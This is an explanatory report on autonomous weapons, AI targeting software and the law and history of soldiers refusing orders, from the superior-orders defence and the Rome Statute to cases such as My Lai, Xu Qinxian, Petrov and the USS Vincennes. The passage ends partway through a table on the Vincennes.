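# Military AI and the Refusal of Orders: Human Officers, Autonomous Weapons and the Chain of Command

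## Weapons, orders and what refusal means

Armed forces depend on obedience and punish most soldiers who disobey. But the law also requires soldiers to refuse some orders, at the very least manifestly unlawful ones, meaning those whose illegality would be obvious to an ordinary soldier who knew the same facts. Software now proposes targets to officers, and some weapons select and attack targets without a further human command. People therefore dispute whether the humans still involved can refuse orders in any useful sense, and whether anyone should build a machine that refuses orders itself.

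In a hypothetical case, a program that sifts drone footage and intercepted phone calls marks a three-storey building as an enemy command post. A major reads the entry and orders a strike, and a captain at a console must release the weapon.

The major has given an order, a direction that a subordinate has a legal duty to carry out if it is lawful. The chain of command is the line of authority that carries orders down and responsibility back up. The captain also works under rules of engagement, the force's instructions on when and how it may use force. These are often stricter than the law. For example, a legal strike may still need a colonel's approval because families live on the top floor.

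The law itself is international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, and three of its rules apply to the building.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. A warship is a military objective by nature, but an apartment block becomes one through its purpose or use, which is harder to establish. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting this law, stresses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that judgements about use depend on nuanced cues that shift with the context. The label "command post" on the major's screen is therefore partly a legal conclusion, even though it looks like a fact.

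Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. No formula determines how much harm is excessive. Killing twelve civilians asleep in the same building as the target might be excessive if the target is one radio operator, but not if it is a brigade headquarters.

Precautions are the steps that attackers must take to spare civilians. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and timing that reduce the harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. In *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, Wolf treats the danger of a wrongly nominated target as part of the duty to verify. The duty to call off an attack is the most directly relevant to refusal, because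 it can arise for the captain at the console after the major has given the order.

The captain also has legal responsibilities of their own. On the ICRC's reading, the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and they remain accountable for that determination.

### Weapons that select targets, software that proposes them

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its sensors measure heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and it strikes when the readings match a general "target profile". The ICRC therefore counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, even though they contain no AI. The ICRC does not count a missile that only steers itself, or one that locks on to a target someone has already defined.

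States have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons. The US definition, in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, is close to the ICRC's and expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the definition in full. The US Congressional Research Service points out that the American categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less on technical sophistication.

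A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action to a person, who formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) says militaries have used such tools since the 1970s, at first as elaborate decision trees. Newer versions learn from data. MetaConstellation, made by the US company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and Palantir claims that users can set their own alerts and ask it questions in plain English. Wood and colleagues object that people criticise "AI" as one thing, when an objection to one kind of system often does not apply to another. This matters here because a captain's chance to refuse depends heavily on which kind of system she is using.

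In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons work only in the execution phase, where they carry out a general decision that people made earlier ("attack vehicles of this type in this area"). Decision-support systems can be used in any phase, though their use in setting the highest goals is probably more aspiration than practice. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it.

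With an autonomous weapon, the captain no longer has a specific building to look at. She knows the area, the period of hours and the target profile, but probably not which object will trigger a strike. The ICRC concludes that the legal assessment must be made at activation and must cover every strike the weapon might make while active, including reasonably foreseeable changes on the ground. It treats activation as the start of the attack, though it acknowledges that views differ. If that is right, her only dependable opportunity to refuse comes before there is a particular target to object to.

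### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on these weapons describe the human role by its place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is *in* the loop when the system cannot attack until that person approves the target. A person is *on* the loop when the system can attack by itself but the person is watching and can stop it. People are *out of* the loop when nobody can step in after activation. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" with operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Real weapons do not fit these categories neatly.

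The clearest example of "on" is the Phalanx, a large rotating cannon that defends ships by shooting down incoming missiles. When too many arrive at once for a crew to handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that finds and fires at them. The operator can cancel an engagement, but with a missile seconds away the veto may be of little use. Michael Horowitz, a professor who oversaw the Pentagon office responsible for US policy on autonomous weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that around 40 militaries have fielded such systems since the early 1980s. The Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun use it to show that the same hardware can fall into different categories depending on how it is configured. This matters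 for refusal because the officer who chooses the mode also decides whether anyone will later have to approve a shot.

Describing people as in or out of the loop doesn't specify who chose the target, as radar-homing missiles show. A pilot who believes that an enemy radar is a legitimate target launches the missile, which later turns on a seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and Horowitz observes that the radar might be on a school. People are out of the loop in the plain sense of the words, but he classes the missile as semi-autonomous because the pilot had a particular target in mind. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects and attacks enemy radar emitters, also flies unsupervised, but it picks its own target, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

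Drones in Ukraine have made that distinction harder to apply. Russian jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone in the last kilometre, so some Ukrainian drones can finish the attack alone ("last-mile autonomy"). If the pilot has already chosen the tank and the drone only tracks it, a person made the selection. But Horowitz describes weapons that may carry a library of permitted targets, and a drone that picks from a library after losing its pilot is closer to selecting the target itself. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final target groups, but according to Just Security each drone could also identify and prioritise targets by computer vision if it lost its signal. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, that reportedly needs no operator at any stage, though this is a wartime claim about an enemy's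 weapon and deserves some caution.

Users may also allow a weapon less autonomy than it is capable of. The US company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can run a whole mission by itself. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said the operator makes the final decision on each engagement, which puts the operator in the loop.

Target-nomination software is formally the easy case for refusal, since a person decides on every strike, but that person does not choose what appears on the screen. Blanchard and Bruun note that software which ranks targets influences which ones its user sees and concentrates on. A captain can reject a building on the list, but she has no comparable way to notice that the program left out the clinic next door.

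### Four acts that share the name of refusal

People use the word "refusal" for four different acts, set out here for the invented case.

| Act | Who acts | Who answers for it | Who can override it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An officer refuses a superior's order | The captain | The captain, possibly before a military court | The major, by relieving her and ordering someone else to fire |
| An operator rejects a machine's recommendation | Whoever reviews the output | That person, along with the commander who decides on the attack | A superior, by ordering the strike anyway |
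| A machine declines an instruction | The system, under rules or training that people gave it | The people who designed, fielded or used it | Whoever controls its settings, or has another tool |
| A supplier forbids a use | The company | The company, chiefly under its contract | The government, by changing supplier or applying legal pressure |

Of these refusals, the law of obedience was written only for an officer's. Its effect is limited because it removes only one person from the operation. If a captain refuses to fire on a building but a lieutenant at the next console is willing to, she avoids taking part in a possible crime, but the building is still destroyed.

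An operator who rejects a program's recommendation is not disobeying an order, because the program holds no rank and checking its output is the operator's job. Blanchard and Bruun argue that safety with these systems depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard what they are shown. The main threat to that is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But once a major has adopted the program's proposal and ordered the strike, a captain who says no is refusing a superior's order and faces the consequences of doing so.

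Machine refusal means that a system declines or departs from an instruction because of a rule or goal it ranks higher. Examples include a drone that will not fly into a prohibited zone and a language model (an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions and can carry out tasks when given tools) that will not help plan a strike on a hospital. A mechanical failure such as a jammed gun does not count. No court can punish the drone, and the ICRC states that, for military AI in general, the humans who use a system must comply with the law, while the system itself has no such duty. Governments also have reasons to dislike software that might refuse instructions. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for fielded systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" and for clear accountability under the chain of command.

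Suppliers are outside that chain. A supplier restriction is a limit on military use that a company sets by contract or usage policy, and it takes effect long before an officer considers a particular target. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in February and March 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon responded with coercive measures. Under the June memorandum, vendors need government approval before they disable, degrade or modify an AI system that US forces depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. The memorandum also orders the termination of contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government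 uses their products, the law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

If a model declines the captain's request, the cause may be a rule that the supplier wrote on purpose, or a behavior that the model picked up in training and that nobody intended for this case. The two can look identical from the console, but the cause determines whether lawyers or engineers should handle the problem.

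### Short of refusal

Soldiers have other options before they refuse outright. The captain can ask for clarification about which floor is meant and how old the footage is. She can delay, openly by asking for ten more minutes of surveillance or quietly by working slowly. She can also refer the matter to a legal adviser or to the colonel. All three options give somebody time to notice an error, and none requires her to accuse the major of ordering a crime.

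The captain can also interpret the order by its purpose. Many armed forces teach mission command, under which a commander states the result wanted and the reason for it, and leaves much of the method to subordinates. Suppose the major wants the building hit to cut off the enemy headquarters inside, and the captain sees the headquarters staff drive away. She then obeys well by holding fire and reporting the move, even though she hasn't carried out the order as worded. But the commander's purpose never permits her to do something the law forbids.

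Software copes badly when circumstances change after an order is given, unless someone has foreseen the change. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A captain who knew why the brigade wanted the formation stopped could ask whether to hunt the tanks one by one, or make a fair guess, but the swarm has only a target profile and a boundary on a map. If the swarm then breaks the law, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

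The question for the rest of this report is whether a person in the chain of command works as a check on unlawful force, and whether a machine could. The captain is a check only if she can see something that the program and the major have not already settled for her, has the time and authority to stop, and is willing to use them. A machine would need a rule that someone can write down or train into it, and sensors good enough to apply that rule to a real building. Someone would also have to decide who may switch the rule off. If the major can, the machine restrains only the captain. If nobody can, a mistaken rule might prevent a ship from firing at an incoming missile.

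## The law on obeying and refusing orders

The captain's legal position depends on whether the major's order is unlawful, and on how obvious that would be to a soldier in her place. She must obey a lawful order, and under the United Kingdom's Armed Forces Act 2006, for example, she can be imprisoned for up to ten years if she doesn't. She must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, and cannot use the order as a defence if she carries it out. When an order is unlawful but not obviously so, the law mostly favours obedience, because she has a defence if she fires but must hope that a court will later agree with her if she refuses.

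The superior orders defence is a subordinate's claim to be excused from a crime because a superior ordered it. *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (Grimal and Pollard, 2021), an article mainly about whether robots should refuse orders, describes how national courts differ. Some always excuse a soldier who followed an order, some excuse one who believed the order was lawful, and others excuse only one who could reasonably have believed so. Customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, rules out the blanket excuse. According to the ICRC, it requires every combatant to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, and it holds subordinates criminally responsible for obeying an order if they knew the act was unlawful or should have known because it was manifestly so.

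International law gives little protection to soldiers who refuse orders. A 1973 draft of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main modern rules on targeting, would have forbidden states to punish anyone for refusing an order to commit a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions. The provision failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed, so protection for those who refuse comes mainly from national law.

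Commanders also use obedience to stop crimes, which is one reason for caution about disobedience. The Lieber Code, which the US government issued to its armies in 1863, allowed an officer to kill on the spot a soldier who was committing violence against civilians and ignored an order to stop.

### From the lifeboats to My Lai

In June 1918 a German submarine torpedoed the *Llandovery Castle*, a Canadian hospital ship, and 234 of the 258 people on board died, according to Press Association's *War Criminals*. The submarine's commander, Patzig, believed the enemy was using hospital ships for military purposes and ordered the attack in violation of German Admiralty policy. He then ordered his crew to fire on the lifeboats, as Quimbee's *In re Dithmar & Boldt* recounts. Patzig disappeared after the war, so the German Supreme Court in Leipzig tried two of his lieutenants, Dithmar and Boldt, in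 1921.

The court held that a subordinate is liable if he knew that the order was illegal, and that it was "perfectly clear" to these men that killing defenceless people in lifeboats was illegal. The New York Times' *4 Years for Sinking a Hospital Ship* (1921) reported that the court convicted them of manslaughter, not murder, because it found that they had fired on the impulse of the moment, and sentenced each to four years. Both men soon escaped with outside help.

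The Doughboy Foundation's *The Great War Atrocity That Changed War Crimes Prosecutions Forever* credits the judgment with establishing that following orders is no defence. The passage it quotes is narrower and makes liability depend on what the subordinate knew. A few weeks before the verdict, Britain's Attorney-General, Sir Gordon Hewart, told Parliament that German law accepted superior orders as a defence unless the subordinate knew both that the act was unlawful and that his superior knew it was. He added that English law recognised no such rule (Hansard, 1921).

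British members of Parliament were asking because the Leipzig court had just acquitted another submarine officer, Karl Neumann, who sank the hospital ship *Dover Castle* on Admiralty orders. Neumann had accepted his superiors' claims that the enemy was misusing hospital ships, so he believed the attack was a lawful reprisal. His case is closer to the captain's than the lifeboat case is, because he too relied on what others told him about the target.

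The Nuremberg Charter of 1945, under which the Allies tried the leading Nazis, was much stricter. Acting on orders did not free a defendant from responsibility, though the tribunal could treat it as a reason for a lighter sentence. The Charter made no exception for someone who had not known the order was criminal. The Israeli international lawyer Yoram Dinstein defended this "no defence" position to the end of his life, according to Articles of War's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024).

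The best-known formulation of manifest unlawfulness comes from Israel. In October 1956 border police shot dead nearly fifty Arab villagers near Kafr Qasim as they came home from work after the start of a curfew they hadn't heard about. A military court convicted eight of the policemen and held that the illegality of a manifestly unlawful order flies over it like a black flag. The wrong had to be plain to anyone whose eye was not blind and whose heart was not corrupt, not just to a lawyer. The District Court of Jerusalem used the same image when it tried Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps.

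Under the black flag test, soldiers must refuse flagrantly unlawful orders but still have the normal duty to obey all others.

Lieutenant William Calley led a platoon at My Lai in March 1968, and a court-martial convicted him of murdering at least 22 Vietnamese civilians. He said his company commander had ordered the killings. The military judge had told the jury to ask whether a person "of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known the order was unlawful. Calley's lawyers argued on appeal that this test was unfair to less intelligent soldiers, and that the standard should be a person of "the commonest understanding". In 1973 the US Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction. The majority thought the wording made no difference in this case, because any soldier would know he could not kill infants and unarmed people who offered no resistance. One judge dissented and preferred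 the more lenient test. The US Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for military trials, has kept the "ordinary sense" wording.

The lieutenants, the policemen and Calley could all see the people they were killing, so the courts did not have to decide how much someone who saw only a line of text on a screen would have known.

### Article 33 of the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute, adopted in July 1998, set up the International Criminal Court. Under its Article 33, reprinted in *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*, an order does not relieve anyone of responsibility unless three conditions all hold.

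The superior orders defence requires that the accused was legally obliged to obey an order from a government or a superior, military or civilian. Software is neither, so an operator who approves a strike because a program recommended it has no such defence if no superior ordered the strike.

The accused must also not have known that the order was unlawful. The test is what that person actually knew. If the captain recognises the building as a school where her cousin teaches, she loses the defence, even though nobody else at a console would have recognised it.

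Finally, the order must not have been manifestly unlawful. A defendant who sincerely believed it was lawful still has no defence if an ordinary soldier would have recognised that it wasn't. The article treats orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful in every case, so in practice the defence matters mostly for war crimes.

These provisions came from a compromise. In Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, Fin-Jasper Langmack, a lawyer at the German Foreign Office writing in a private capacity, describes two camps at the Rome negotiations. One held that an order to commit an international crime can never create a duty to obey, and that the accused should rely on other defences such as duress or mistake of fact. The other, led by the United States, argued that soldiers often cannot judge legality in the confusion of war and shouldn't have to choose between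 being punished for disobeying and being punished for obeying. The US-led camp secured the defence, but the other camp had genocide and crimes against humanity excluded from it.

Vallini (2026) offers a more principled reading in *Ordine guidance, ordine coercion*, in which an order never makes a crime right but can provide a limited excuse if it causes a mistake or amounts to duress. Vallini reads Article 33 as a separate defence based on instinctive obedience. If that is correct, the defence fits a captain who fires on command, as she was trained to, much better than one who had twenty minutes to study the footage.

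The court first discussed the defence in the case of Al Hassan, who served the armed group Ansar Dine when it ruled Timbuktu. His lawyers had barely argued the point, but the judges still gave the article a narrow interpretation. They held that the defence covers only people who commit a crime, not those who assist or contribute to it. Langmack objects that nothing in the drafting history supports this, and that someone arranging logistics from a distant command centre may find it harder to judge an order's legality than the soldier on the spot.

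His objection clearly applies to targeting software. Suppose a sergeant is ordered to prepare the intercepted calls from which the program produces its target list, and she never sees the building. If she were charged with assisting an unlawful strike, then under the Al Hassan reading she could not use the superior orders defence. She would have to argue that she lacked the knowledge or purpose that the crime requires.

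### Three national rules

US law presumes that a superior's order is lawful. The Manual for Courts-Martial says that a subordinate disobeys at their own peril, and that the presumption applies unless the order is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. If an officer refuses an order, a military judge may decide months later that it was lawful, and the officer's honest belief that it wasn't is usually not a defence. An officer who obeys an unlawful order has a defence unless they knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.

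Germany gives soldiers more grounds to refuse. Grimal and Pollard trace this to the Nazi period, when soldiers swore unconditional obedience to Hitler personally. Under section 11 of the German Soldiers Act, it is not disobedience to ignore an order that violates human dignity, whether the soldier's own or someone else's, or that has no service purpose. A soldier must not carry out an order if doing so would be a crime. A soldier who obeys anyway is guilty only if they recognise the crime, or if it is obvious from the circumstances known to them.

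Grimal and Pollard conclude that a German soldier should apparently evaluate the reasoning behind each command, which seems too strong. The Act lets soldiers refuse on grounds of dignity or service purpose, but it doesn't require them to evaluate every order. A soldier who wrongly thinks one of these grounds applies generally escapes punishment only if the mistake was unavoidable. German soldiers therefore also take some risk when they refuse, though they have more arguments available than Americans do.

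Australia puts more weight on asking questions. Its doctrine tells members to seek clarification of an ambiguous order and, if they can't get it, to follow the law of armed conflict. The Defence Force Discipline Act 1982 excuses a member who obeyed an unlawful order if they did not know it was unlawful and could not reasonably have been expected to know. For war crimes, Australia's Criminal Code has a separate defence that follows the three conditions of Article 33, according to the text in CJAD's *Manifestly unlawful order*.

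Some states use moral language in their rules on refusing orders. Canada's code of conduct describes a manifestly unlawful order as one that would shock the conscience of every reasonable, right-thinking person. The constitution of the Democratic Republic of the Congo frees people from obeying orders that manifestly infringe human rights, public freedoms or morality.

### The dispute over the lawmakers' video

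Americans have recently disputed whether a retired officer may even remind soldiers of these rules. In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, released a 90-second video addressed to service members and intelligence staff. One of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, said, "You can refuse illegal orders." Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees' Speech?* says the video came amid growing tension between Congress and the administration over US attacks on boats that allegedly carried drugs. ABC News (2026) noted that the lawmakers did not specify which orders they meant. KIOS's *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon action against Mark Kelly over illegal orders video* (2026) reports that President Trump called the video "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!"

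Federal prosecutors tried to indict all six, but a grand jury in Washington refused on 10 February 2026. The Pentagon pursued only Kelly, the group's only military retiree (Stars and Stripes, 2026). In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had sent him a letter of censure and begun a process that could reduce his retirement rank and pension. In the letter, Hegseth accused him of having "counseled disobedience", among other things (Rizzo, *Judge halts Hegseth's bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message*).

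Kelly sued, and on 12 February Judge Richard Leon blocked the censure and disciplinary proceedings while the case continues, finding that the Pentagon had probably violated Kelly's right to free speech. Active-duty troops can be punished for insubordinate remarks, but Leon said that federal courts had never applied those limits to retirees. OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly's punishment* (2026) reported that the government filed notice of an appeal on 24 February.

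At the appeal hearing, the government's lawyer argued that retired officers who don't want the obligations of military membership must give up its benefits. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* reports that the administration also contends Kelly's later criticism of military decisions supports the inference that he was encouraging troops to disobey lawful orders. Just Security's *Lessons from the Pentagon's Empty Case Against Mark Kelly* counters that he was clearly referring to illegal orders. The appeal was still pending and the injunction still in force in mid-September 2026, according to the tabloid site RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026).

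The courts in Kelly's case are deciding what a retired officer may say, so their ruling will not settle when a serving officer must obey. Kelly's own lawyers rely on the presumption that orders are lawful unless patently illegal. Even if he wins, a sailor ordered to fire on a suspected drug boat will be no better able to tell whether the order is illegal.

### When a machine supplies the facts

The test of manifest unlawfulness depends on what the subordinate can see, so what the targeting program shows on the captain's screen matters a great deal.

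Suppose first that the captain sees only a map reference and the words "command post", but the building is full of families and has no military use. Under the Rome Statute, she may not need the superior orders defence, because the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent and she believes she is attacking a headquarters. If a court did find a crime, she would probably meet all three conditions of Article 33: the major had authority over her, she didn't know the order was unlawful, and an ordinary soldier could not have recognised this from the screen. US law presumes the order lawful and would excuse her for obeying it. Under German law, the order has an apparent service purpose, involves no visible affront to human dignity, and is not obviously criminal in the circumstances known to her. In all three systems, she is fairly safe legally if she fires but at risk if she refuses on a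 hunch.

If live footage showed children in the courtyard and nothing military, an ordinary soldier would see that the label was probably wrong. If the major looked at the same footage and ordered the strike anyway, the order would be manifestly unlawful. Neither Article 33 nor the US defence would protect a subordinate who carried it out, and German law would forbid her to fire.

But the footage might also show aerials on the roof and armed guards at the door. The building may then be a lawful target even with children inside, and the legality of the attack would depend on proportionality. Under the Rome Statute, such an attack is a crime only if the attacker knows that the civilian harm would be *clearly* excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The captain can count the children, but she may not know whether the building houses one radio operator or the staff of a brigade,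 so she may be unable to tell whether the order is criminal.

In that situation the order is still presumed lawful for an American captain, who refuses it at her own risk. A German captain could argue that the order violates the children's dignity, but the argument is uncertain because the law of armed conflict tolerates some incidental civilian deaths. An Australian captain is instructed to ask, which is the most useful instruction of the three. The rules of engagement give all three captains a simpler ground for stopping, because they can check whether the colonel has approved the strike.

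Under this test, the less a console shows, the safer its operator is in court, so an armed force could reduce its soldiers' legal exposure by giving them worse information. The duty to take feasible precautions works against this, because it binds the captain as well as the people who planned the attack. However, few precautions may be feasible for someone who has a label and a button but no access to the footage. The Rome Statute also does not list failure to take precautions as a separate war crime.

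Walker-Munro's *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, a summary of his 2023 article, is the fullest treatment of orders in this setting. It covers "autonomous military systems", which include advisory software as well as weapons. He starts from the ordinary presumption that an order is lawful if it is not manifestly illegal and falls within the superior's professional competence, unlike an order to walk the superior's dog. In his view, a soldier has a duty to disobey an order when there is good reason to believe it is unlawful, but that reason must be a mistake about the facts, not a moral objection alone.

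Walker-Munro says the duty to disobey unlawful orders requires soldiers to be aware that they might receive one, especially where autonomous systems are involved, and to be willing to ask whether an order is legal. How much it requires of them depends on their rank and experience, and on whether there is an emergency. Before an order is issued, personnel must be able to take reasonable steps to validate the system's output, for example by comparing it with observation from the ground, the air or a satellite. Commanders and subordinates both need enough information about the target to meet their own legal obligations. He thinks autonomous systems won't significantly change the duty to disobey, though they will "mutate it into a new form".

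Walker-Munro's account of trust is less convincing. He compares these systems to an aircraft's autopilot, which passengers trust because it is highly reliable, even if they don't understand it. Yet he also warns that a system's past reliability doesn't guarantee its future performance. Both can be true, but together they leave the captain without a usable standard. If the program has been right about the last two hundred buildings, its record gives her a reason to believe the label on this one, and she has a "good reason" to doubt it only if somebody shows her evidence against it. Walker-Munro answers that armed forces must build in the means to question the data. In that case, the duty to disobey depends mostly on decisions other people made long before the order.

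None of these texts shows how often soldiers refuse orders. Cases reach court when a soldier obeys an order and is charged with a war crime, or refuses one and is court-martialed. If a captain refuses to fire and the major reconsiders, there is no case to report. The law reports include Calley's appeal over the My Lai killings, but no judgment about Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who intervened to protect villagers there the same morning.

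## Cases in which officers refused, hesitated or complied

On 16 March 1968 Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson intervened to protect villagers at My Lai from American soldiers, though he had not been ordered to kill anyone himself. He was flying a small observation helicopter over the village with a crew of two, and he could see a ditch full of bodies and no sign of an enemy. When American infantrymen moved towards villagers sheltering in a bunker, he landed between the two groups and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they fired on the villagers. Nobody fired, and he persuaded a gunship pilot to fly the villagers to safety. His protests over the radio and back at base helped bring about an order to stop the killing.

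The lieutenants on the ground outranked Thompson, but he did not answer to them because he belonged to an aviation unit. The army first gave him a medal with a citation that falsely described the morning's events, while a powerful congressman wanted him court-martialled. The army did not honour him for what he had actually done until 1998. The evidence is strong because the army's own inquiry, under Lieutenant General William Peers, questioned Thompson, his surviving crewman and many of the soldiers.

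### The general who would not go to Beijing

Whereas Thompson obstructed orders given to others, Major General Xu Qinxian refused one that his superiors gave him in person. On 18 May 1989 he was in hospital with a kidney stone when his headquarters called him to a meeting. At about four that afternoon, senior officers told him that the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, wanted his 38th Group Army in Beijing to enforce martial law against the pro-democracy demonstrations. He was to send 15,000 troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles, with weapons and ammunition, by 20 May.

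Most of the detail about Xu Qinxian's refusal comes from his secret court-martial in 1990. The New York Times (2025) reported in *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* that a six-hour video of the trial had leaked onto YouTube, and *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (Human Rights in China, 2025) includes an English transcript. Xu told the judges that he first asked practical questions, such as what "other weapons" meant (heavy machine guns), and then objected. He said that this was a mass political movement that called for a political solution, and that if the leadership had to use the field army, it should keep it in the suburbs as a deterrent. He also said that the lines are clear in combat, but that here "good people and bad people" were mixed together. He warned that carrying out the task might make a man a sinner of history.

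Xu did not tell the court that the order was illegal. According to the indictment and a superior's testimony, he had said that such an order should come from the state and not the Party. That would have been the nearest thing to a legal objection, but Xu denied saying it.

Xu's refusal was also narrow. He relayed the order by telephone to his army's political commissar, who testified that Xu added, "I cannot execute this order. I cannot command." Xu held that the unit should obey, but he was unwilling to take part himself. His lawyer called this "passive non-execution" and contrasted it with obstructing the troops. The prosecutor replied that a commander who won't command is disobeying. The 38th Group Army went into Beijing under other officers and took part in the killing of 3 and 4 June. Xu was sentenced to five years in prison, a sentence the authorities never made public, according to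 *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen's protesters*.

The video is unusually good evidence of what both sides said at the trial, but weaker evidence of what happened at the meeting. The prosecutors read out written statements, and Xu had good reason to play down his defiance in front of military judges.

### Testing the stories about Arkhipov and Petrov

Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of a Soviet submarine brigade, was aboard the submarine B-59 on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. The submarine carried one nuclear torpedo. The National Interest's *How 1 Russian Submarine During the Cuban Missile Crisis* gives the popular version, in which Captain Valentin Savitsky ordered a launch under American depth charges, but the rules required his officers' unanimous agreement, and Arkhipov refused and persuaded him to surface.

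The National Security Archive (2022), a research group in Washington, describes a different sequence of events, with no vote. The submarine had already surfaced that night to charge its batteries. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower with searchlights on and fired their cannon nearby. Savitsky thought the war had started, called for an urgent dive and told his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway, and Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the torpedo officer, partly because the stairway was blocked.

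The evidence for it is thin and comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine and told the story in 2012. Three of B-59's crew support the claim that Savitsky called for the dive and the torpedo, but none of them witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov spoke publicly about that night only once, in 1997. He said that within a couple of minutes it became clear that the plane had fired past the boat, and he left out his own part. The brigade's report to Moscow after the voyage did not mention the incident. Arkhipov continued his career and retired as a vice admiral.

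The sources indicate that Arkhipov probably helped a frightened colleague to see the situation correctly. This is a smaller claim than that of the Archive's director, Thomas Blanton, who said in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world," according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. Nobody had given Arkhipov an order that he could have refused.

In September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system reported American missile launches. He took about five minutes to decide and then recorded a malfunction instead of reporting an attack, according to WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017). RFE/RL reports that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as a launch, and that the program that should have filtered out such readings had failed.

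Petrov always said that he had relied more on gut feeling than on logic, although he also told The Washington Post that people don't start a war with only five missiles. The evidence doesn't establish that he averted a nuclear war. He had no power to launch anything, and his job was to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. According to a page at the National Security Archive, he was certain that if he had reported an attack, "nobody would have said a word against it". His doubt was therefore important, but his statement doesn't show what the Soviet leaders would have done once their ground radars showed nothing.

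Petrov's superiors questioned him intensely, praised him and promised him a reward that never came. They later reprimanded him over paperwork and reassigned him, but it is not clear that this was punishment for his decision. Petrov said the false alarm had embarrassed senior officers and scientists, which is a plausible explanation, but it is his own account. Nearly everything known about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later, after a Soviet general's memoirs had made the incident public.

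Xu accepted the facts his superiors gave him but refused to do what they wanted. Petrov did not object to his orders, but he did not believe the alarm. An officer who works with targeting software may need to be able to refuse an order and to doubt the information behind it, and a person who is good at one is not necessarily good at the other.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport. The ship shot it down seven minutes later, killing about 290 people. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's memories with data tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system.

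| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 06:47 | An aircraft over Bandar Abbas, sending a civilian code | "Unknown, assumed enemy", the standard label for flights from Iran |
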